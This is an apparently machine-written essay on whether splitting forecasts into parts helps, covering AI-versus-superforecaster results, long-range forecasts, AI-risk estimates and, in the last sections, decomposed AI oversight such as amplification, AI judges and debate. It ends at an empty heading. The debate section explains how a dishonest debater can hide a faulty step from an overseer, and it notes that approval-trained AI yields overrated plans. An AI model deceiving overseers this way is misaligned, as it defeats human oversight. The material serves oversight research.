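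Learning the weights greatly improved calibration but improved the ranking of cases only a little. The leading model that received all four signals ranked cases almost as well as the formula, but its Brier score was 0.206, against the formula's 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 percent of the cases, so a forecaster who always answered 22 percent would have scored 0.173. The model had useful signals but combined them into probabilities less accurate than a constant guess, much as the doctors in Einhorn's study rated the right features but drew poor conclusions from them.

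### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its estimate grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

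The ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets also pose a problem, because forecasters receive the current market price and could do well simply by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest.

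Competitions in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, the four best individual forecasters were all human. In another summer 2026 competition, AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

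Cassi's system, which led ForecastBench in July, does split questions. It writes sub-questions and search queries, gathers recent information, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final answer. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no score for a version without the sub-questions, so the system's success is no better evidence for splitting than the habits of successful human forecasters.

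## Does splitting help with outcomes decades away?

No published study appears to have compared split and direct forecasts of events 20 years away and checked both against what happened. The best long-range record consists of direct forecasts. Specialists foresaw some slow changes 25 years ahead, on questions the researchers had chosen to give them a chance of success. Forecasters have split very long-range questions, notably about AI, into parts, but most of those questions are still unresolved.

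### Why the record is thin

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past forecasts that looked ten years or more ahead and found little to learn from. Many were vague, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, which left "reliable" undefined. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But the forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for their forecasts. Often there was also no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the past trend, so a correct forecast might just have been an easy one.

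Muehlhauser also found very few studies that could show what made some forecasts more accurate than others. This is the most serious gap for anyone interested in splitting, because filling it would require randomly assigning forecasting methods and then waiting at least ten years.

Muehlhauser thinks Tetlock's two large projects come closest to filling the gap, though most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked no more than six months ahead. In the earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, specialists answered questions about events 1 to 25 years away, such as whether a country would spend a larger share of its budget on defence ten years later. But only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in a 2005 book, and "long-term" in the book usually means three to five years.

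Over those shorter periods, specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or the base rates for changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. Accuracy declined as forecasts extended further into the future, at a rate that depended on the region, period and topic.

Tetlock's book covers one kind of splitting, in exercises about the possible futures of Canada and Japan. Experts judged the probabilities of broad outcomes and of more detailed scenarios that would lead to them. The probabilities they gave the detailed scenarios added up to more than 100 percent, as support theory predicts, and thinking through the scenarios tended to make their forecasts less accurate.

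### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The 25-year forecasts from Expert Political Judgment came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored two sets of them. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters judged whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The forecasters made about 6,500 forecasts in all.

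The table gives their Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every case the same probability, equal to how often change happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Question | Years ahead | Cases that changed | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
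| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse over longer periods partly because more cases changed, which makes any forecast harder. Comparing each score with the base rate adjusts for this. On nuclear weapons, specialists' error was still only half the base rate's after 25 years. On borders, both groups beat the base rate by about a third over five and ten years, but only by about an eighth over 25. Subject knowledge made no difference to the border forecasts.

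These results are impressive for people who spent about a minute on each country, but the nuclear results depend on only three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. Thousands of forecasts about the same few events cannot show how well specialists would do on other events.

The questions may also have been easy. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the study, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Over 25 years, specialists did so 97 percent of the time and generalists 89 percent. The paper suggests that most of the questions were easy, that the forecasters were unusually gifted, or both. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a placid period of history.

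A single catastrophe could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and other forecasters put it at 13 percent. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, the specialists' average Brier score over the two periods that have ended would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Good forecasts over periods without a disaster are therefore weak evidence about who best understands rare disasters.

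All of these were direct judgments, so the study cannot show whether splitting would have helped. It does suggest that averaging several people's forecasts is an easier way to reduce error. Averaging helped most at 25 years, perhaps because much of the disagreement at that distance was random.

### Splitting by time and by cause

A forecaster can split a long period into shorter ones. If the chance of a change in each period is *f*, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one change in *T* periods is

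1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. When people gave a five-year probability of 10 percent or more, their longer forecasts were usually lower than this formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues think people probably stayed too close to their first number, as they often do when estimating how risk builds up.

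But the formula would have given poor forecasts of borders as a group. About 10 percent of the borders on the list changed within five years, and only 23 percent within 25 years. One likely reason is that the least stable borders tend to change first, so a border that has survived five years is probably safer than it seemed at the start. Someone who applies 10 percent to every five-year period ignores this and overestimates the chance of change. Silver may have made a similar mistake by ignoring what each victory would reveal about Trump, though that would have made his estimate too low.

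Splitting a forecast by cause can reveal disagreements that a direct forecast hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18 percent chance that North Korea will be a nuclear power by 2007. One gives the state a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb. The other gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb.

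North Korea survived and tested a bomb, so both forecasts would have scored 0.67. But each person was nearly right about one part and badly wrong about the other. If they had compared reasons and each accepted the other's better number, their forecast would have been 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and scored 0.04. Even averaging the parts would have given 0.55 × 0.55, or 30 percent, and a score of 0.49. Averaging their final answers would have left them at 18 percent.

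They would not have known in 1997 which numbers were better, and averaging the parts would have made their forecast less accurate if North Korea had collapsed. With the split, they would still have known what to argue about. They would also have had an early result to learn from, because the state's survival became clearer every year.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method that uses splitting to find such early results. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested it on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events in the coming decades that would substantially change that estimate.

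The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. They then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event happened. After a first round of quick answers, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising questions.

One superforecaster's answers show how a branch works. This person put the overall chance of extinction at 0.1 percent. The event was that by 2030, AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from doing things such as voting, moving freely or using their money. The forecaster gave this a 0.5 percent chance but said it would raise the chance of extinction to 10 percent. The two branches have to average out to the original estimate, so if *x* is the chance of extinction without the event,

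0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × *x* = 0.1%.

This makes *x* about 0.05 percent, so half of the forecaster's total estimate came from an event with a 1 in 200 chance of happening.

The researchers measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the answer to each question. Let *u* be the original estimate of the risk. The size of a change from *u* to a new estimate *p* is

D(*p*) = *p* ln(*p*/*u*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *u*)].

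The question's value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For this forecaster, D is 0.367 if the event happens and 0.00015 if it does not, so the value is about 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015, or 0.0020. Learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction would have a value of 0.0079, so the forecaster can expect the question's answer to remove about 25 percent of their uncertainty.

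That was exceptional, since the same question removed an average of 3.6 percent across all eight superforecasters, and most of that average came from this one person. The highest average was 6.3 percent, for a question about AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050 and the world failing to respond effectively. Even the best near-term questions would leave these forecasters with most of their uncertainty about the end of the century.

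Still, the method found better questions than the ones people usually ask. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). "Informative" here means only that people expect the answers to change their minds. When the first answers arrive in 2030, researchers can check whether people do change their minds, but they won't yet know whether those changes made the long-run forecasts more accurate.

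Conditional trees may not settle large disagreements either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people searched for near-term questions whose answers would bring their views together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

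McCaslin and colleagues also came close to comparing a split with a direct forecast. In their main survey, in July 2023, the superforecasters' direct estimates of the chance of extinction averaged 0.25 percent. Early the next year, seven of them considered four events together, which gives 16 combinations. They estimated the chance of each combination and the chance of extinction given that combination. A spreadsheet then calculated the overall risk, as in the flight-delay example but with 16 branches instead of two. The results averaged 0.94 percent, almost four times the average direct estimate from the main survey.

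In one part of the tree, AI systems caused mass deaths and experts also concluded that extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical to make. The superforecasters gave this combination of events a 2.82 percent chance and put the risk of extinction at 6.21 percent if both happened. It therefore contributed 0.0282 × 6.21, or about 0.18 percentage points, which is nearly a fifth of the total risk.

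The increase came mainly from two people, who raised their overall estimates from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the increase may have come from thinking through the scenarios or from developments in AI during the months between the surveys. An increase fits the finding that listing ways for an event to happen makes it seem more likely. The comparison does not show which estimate was more accurate.

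AI forecasters could make such trees much easier to build. But every branch needs a conditional forecast, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### Early results from a long tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The questions were about outcomes from the next few years to the end of the century. By the time the institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

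Forecasters greatly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
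| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Some of these questions might have suited a split into capacity, cost and growth, but the published results don't compare split forecasts with direct ones.

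Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. With that improvement, there was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but not that they beat the trend formula.

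The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So far, then, short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. This limits what an overseer could learn by testing people on near-term parts of a distant question, because the people who do best on the parts may have no special insight into how those parts lead to the outcome.

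### Carlsmith's six premises

Three well-known forecasts about AI show how people split long-range questions in practice. They are famous partly because their conclusions were striking, so they are weak evidence of how splitting usually performs. None of their target dates has arrived, so a forecast that looks wrong today could still turn out to be right.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the real world. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on the earlier premises.

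| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
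| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a total of about 5 percent, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises can produce a figure like that. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh gives 10 percent, and so does treating the first two premises as certain.

Outside reviewers who worked through the same argument gave estimates ranging from far below 1 percent to well over 50 percent. Splitting made it easier to see where they disagreed, but it did not lead them to agree.

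Good Judgment later had superforecasters rate each premise and also the conclusion. Their estimates of the conclusion were generally lower than Carlsmith's. Each person's direct forecast can be compared with the product of their premise ratings, but only if that product is calculated separately for each person. Suppose three people rate two premises at 90 and 10 percent, 50 and 50 percent, and 10 and 90 percent. Their products are 9, 25 and 9 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. The median rating of each premise is 50 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 25 percent. If everyone's direct forecast equaled their own product, the median direct forecast would be 9 percent, and comparing it with 25 percent would make the group look inconsistent.

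As of December 2026, the first two premises look considerably more likely than Carlsmith's figures of 65 and 80 percent. AI systems match top human forecasters, and companies are competing to build more capable agents. No AI system has yet done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and the other premises remain disputed. If the first two premises were certain and his other figures stayed the same, his overall estimate would be 9.9 percent.

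However, anyone who updates the first premise should probably update the later ones too. Carlsmith's 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems covers both worlds where powerful AI arrives in 2030 and worlds where it arrives in 2065. If it arrives early, researchers will have had less time to make it safe.

The premises may also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A careless company could deploy a dangerous system even if a safe one would have been only slightly harder to build, so the third premise is not strictly necessary. If catastrophe had a 2 percent chance when the first two premises hold and the third does not, this route would add 0.52 × 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.6 percentage points. That is small compared with the original 5 percent, but it would be a much larger share of the total for someone who thought safe systems would be easy to build.

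### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) asks when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra split the question into four main parts:

- how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods
- how quickly better methods would reduce that amount
- how quickly computation would get cheaper
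- how much someone would be willing to spend

The forecast date is when the largest affordable training run becomes big enough.

The first part was by far the most uncertain. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, called anchors. If a human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years or so. Cotra estimated that all of evolution took roughly 10⁴¹, which is 17 orders of magnitude more. She gave some weight to both extremes but most to estimates in between, based on neural networks of about the brain's size or on the amount of information in the human genome.

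Unlike Carlsmith, Cotra gave this part a range instead of a single value, much as Sandberg and colleagues did for the Drake equation. This produced a distribution of dates with a median of about 2050. In 2022, she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI could be transformative with a narrower set of abilities, such as automating AI research.

Some of the error seems to lie in the value Cotra gave the second part. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every eight months cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 180, compared with a factor of 4 for halving every two and a half years.

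Cotra also assumed that spending would double every two years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Combined with her assumed progress in methods, these trends would double the effective size of the largest training run about 1.3 times a year. The extra factor of 45 from five years of faster progress in methods equals about five and a half doublings, which would bring the forecast date forward by about four years, even if progress then slowed to the rate she had assumed.

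Yudkowsky made a more basic criticism in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation used by a brain or by evolution is a poor guide to how much AI needs, because AI can use computation in completely different ways. If he is right, the estimate was split into the wrong parts, and better values for the anchors would not fix it. The date when transformative AI arrives would not settle this alone, since a model built on the wrong parts can still produce a reasonable date.

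The parts also depend on each other. Better AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more research into methods, and these lead to better AI. A model with a separate trend for each part leaves out much of this feedback and so can make transformative AI seem too far away.

### Ten steps to a 0.4 percent chance

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at or below the cost of human labour. They then multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before, to reach the estimate in the title.

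| Step by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
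| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The five possible derailments matter less than their number suggests, although this estimate looks like an obvious candidate for the multiple-stage fallacy. Removing all five raises the total only from 0.4 to 1.1 percent. Changing the figure for the cost of running AI from 16 to 80 percent would have a larger effect, raising the total fivefold to 2 percent.

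Dependence between the steps could matter about as much. The two writers understood that each probability had to be conditional on the earlier steps, but it is hard to fully imagine a world in which those steps have happened. The fourth step assumes a world that already has cheap AI that can do intellectual work and learns faster than people. That AI could help design robots and chip factories. If the fourth and fifth steps each had a 90 percent chance in such a world, the overall probability would be 1.2 percent. With the higher figure for cost as well, it would be 5.9 percent, nearly 15 times the original estimate.

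As of December 2026, none of the ten steps has failed, and 17 years remain. No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has stopped AI progress. The cost step already looks too pessimistic for at least one kind of skilled work. Alexander notes that a forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas AI systems can now produce forecasts of similar quality far more conveniently. But forecasting doesn't require robots, and AI could transform office work by 2043 without meeting the paper's definition. Because the low estimate depends partly on that definition, fast progress in software alone cannot refute it.

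### Were direct forecasts any better?

All three forecasts now seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, at least in some of their parts. Splitting may not be to blame, because people who forecast AI progress directly made the same mistake. The superforecasters, for example, gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that had overestimated it, and only slightly.

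Todd's forecast from March 2025 shows how a split can identify the right causes and still give numbers that are too low. He named four drivers of progress: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and better software for turning models into agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But when he extended the trend to predict AI abilities at the end of 2026, his predictions were too modest.

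A shared belief that AI would advance slowly would affect both direct estimates and the parts of a split. To find out whether splitting made the error larger or smaller, researchers would need direct forecasts of the same outcomes, made at the same time by people with the same information. Carlsmith, Cotra, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were each trying to answer a question about AI rather than make this comparison.

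## What happens when AI oversight itself is decomposed?

Experiments in which people or AI systems judged work piece by piece have had mixed results. Splitting the work helped AI systems find facts in long papers and notice gaps in answers, but it made some AI judges less accurate. None of these tasks was a forecast, and the researchers could check the answers to all of them. An overseer of long-run plans would also face two problems that ordinary forecasters do not. An argument can be wrong even when nobody can find the faulty step, and an AI trained to win approval tends to produce plans that the overseer overrates.

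### How iterated amplification works

The method Christiano and colleagues proposed starts with an AI that answers at random. A person receives a question, writes a subquestion that would help, and gets a reply from a copy of the AI. After repeating this a fixed number of times, the person writes a final answer. The early replies are useless, so at first the person must rely on their own knowledge and can answer only easy questions. By training to predict those answers, the AI learns to answer easy questions too. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, the AI trains on the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

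Consulting a person every time would be impractical, so a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines replies, and then generates the training data. On the five puzzles, this model needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas an AI trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of them.

The researcher Beth Barnes described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021) as imitating a growing tree. The first AI imitates a person doing small tasks alone, and the next imitates a person who can give tasks to copies of the first. If each person asks four subquestions, the AI trained in the sixth round imitates a tree with 4⁵, or 1,024, questions at the bottom. It answers without working through the tree, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

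Suppose the question is whether free nursery places for all three-year-olds would leave people better off in twenty years. Two levels of subquestions might look like this:

- How would the places affect the children as adults?
  - How many children would attend who otherwise would not?
  - How did children from similar schemes fare in their twenties, compared with similar children who stayed at home?
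- How would the places affect parents?
  - How many more parents would work, and for how many years?
  - How much would this change their later pay and pensions?
- What would the country give up to pay for the places?
  - What would each place cost once nurseries had to recruit enough staff?
  - Which taxes would rise, or which services would shrink?
- What could make the scheme fail?
  - Would quality fall if the scheme grew quickly?
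  - How likely is a later government to cancel it?

Copies of the AI answer the lower questions, and the person uses their replies to answer the upper ones and then the original. In the next round, a copy can answer "How would the places affect parents?" directly, so the person can ask something more detailed. The person still has to decide how much a parent's extra income matters compared with a child's later health. Several answers also depend on what jobs will exist in twenty years, so a wrong guess about that would affect the estimates for both parents and children.

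Christiano and colleagues argue that even if ten copies of the AI working together do only 10 percent better than one, their answers are still worth training on. But mistakes can accumulate. In the puzzles, the AI was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on harder questions because it needed several correct replies. If an answer depends on getting all 1,024 bottom questions right, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the answer has only a 36 percent chance of being right. This is less of a problem when estimating quantities, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

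### Judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Some judges saw a subclaim and the quotations about it, while others saw the main claim and had to assume that the subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

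| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row of results. Under three other rules, the version with subclaims was 67, 59 or 55 percent accurate, so its small advantage over quotations alone means little. The experts who had read the whole review supplied the correct answers, so the test could not show whether splitting the task is more accurate than reading the whole review.

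The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim said a film was about high-school activists. The quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to people in their twenties. This was clear from several remarks across the review, but not from any short quotation. Under one of the rules, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. People who saw the shortened fault tree for a car similarly overlooked what had been left out.

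Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a much larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries at each level. They did not have to read the book, and each judgment from someone who had read it would have cost over 50 times as much.

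For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated across levels.

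In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for her hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and described a marriage proposal. People who judged the next level up compared the new summary only with the summaries below it, so they couldn't notice the mistake. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A policy could have similar effects if it made thousands of small decisions slightly worse and each effect seemed too minor to include in a report.

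Ought later used decomposition to improve an AI research assistant. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a method that picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and used it to answer a question. They found the step that had failed, split it or changed it, and tried again. The table shows accuracy on papers they had set aside for testing.

| Task | Original method | Final method |
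|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? (48 trials) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| How many participants kept to the treatment? (135 groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Most of the gain came from helping the model use long papers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent on the first task but only 10 percent on the second. The developers also had the correct answers throughout, so they could see which changes worked. Someone who wants to improve how the nursery question is broken up would have to wait twenty years for the answers.

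### AI judges with and without a split

Newer experiments compare holistic and decomposed judges more directly. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses in 1,000 pairs with known correct choices. The holistic judge reasoned about each pair and chose a response. The decomposed judge answered many narrow questions, each about which response was better in one respect, and chose the response favored by the majority of its answers. An AI had written these questions based on the holistic judge's mistakes on other pairs.

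| Judge | Holistic | Decomposed | Pairs the decomposed judge left tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

These figures exclude ties. Splitting made the two weaker judges significantly worse, and the fullest version needed about 282 model calls per pair instead of one. The weakest judge did no better with questions written by the strongest, so the problem seems to have been its own answers. Splitting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9 to 91.5 percent on one set of dangerous requests, but lowered it by 27 percent on a set of safe, borderline requests.

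Other researchers expect splitting to help weaker judges most. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate research papers, uses marking schemes with hundreds of items and suggests that more reliable judges will need less detailed schemes. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) cites a study in which repeatedly splitting the marking criteria made AI judges more accurate.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the judges split. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference fully supported the candidate. Judges had to mark down incomplete answers. In one design, they split the candidate into separate claims and checked each against the reference. In another, they split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part.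 The table shows accuracy on 200 questions, where half of the candidate answers were incomplete.

| Judge | Holistic | Split the candidate | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

A judge who checks every claim in an answer can find them all correct and still miss what the answer leaves out. On another 200 questions, where the wrong answers were popular misconceptions, splitting each candidate answer into claims worked at least as well as judging it as a whole.

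Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting lists of correct answers in half, which favours a judge who checks a list. When Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and treated omissions more leniently, splitting the candidate came out slightly ahead and splitting the reference came last. The result still matters for long-run plans, because an overseer who splits a nursery plan into its claims might confirm every one and miss an effect the plan never mentions. Finding that effect would take a separate list of possible effects, and nobody has a complete reference list for the next twenty years.

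In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested people and AI together on fact-checking. Their AI split each sentence into factual claims, searched for evidence on each claim and then rated the sentence. It rated 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. Using the human ratings only where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, and showing those raters the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 percent.

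Showing people the AI's explanations, ratings and confidence made them rely on it too much. AI forecasters combined related forecasts better when they could read the reasons behind them, but a person may find a bad reason convincing. Even the quotations stopped helping once the raters had practised, so the best kind of help changed over time. The experiment shows the value of combining people with AI, but it can't show whether splitting sentences helped because it had no comparison with an AI that checked whole sentences.

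### A fault that nobody can find

In all these experiments, someone knew the right answer and could trace a mistake to a particular step. Tracing mistakes can fail in debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The debaters split the dispute into smaller claims until they reach one that the person can check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports trials with people as debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

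They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent cannot tell which. If the opponent picks one, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each half.

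The trials produced similar arguments about physics, such as how a ball on a string moves. A debater builds one by choosing plausible subclaims. Each would be true if the debater's answer were right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After choosing ten, a debater with a wrong answer has about five false subclaims to build on but does not know which ones are false. If a long argument has one fault in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it. The judge would also find no fault in an honest argument of the same length, so the check barely distinguishes the two.

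Barnes and Christiano think this may be an important limit on amplification as well as debate. Both methods accept a conclusion when the steps they examine look sound. They argue that experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check to that standard. An official who has watched many childcare schemes might rightly expect a new one to fail, but be unable to break that judgment into checkable steps. An AI could have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, a version that people can check may be far too long to produce.

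### Betting on the subclaims

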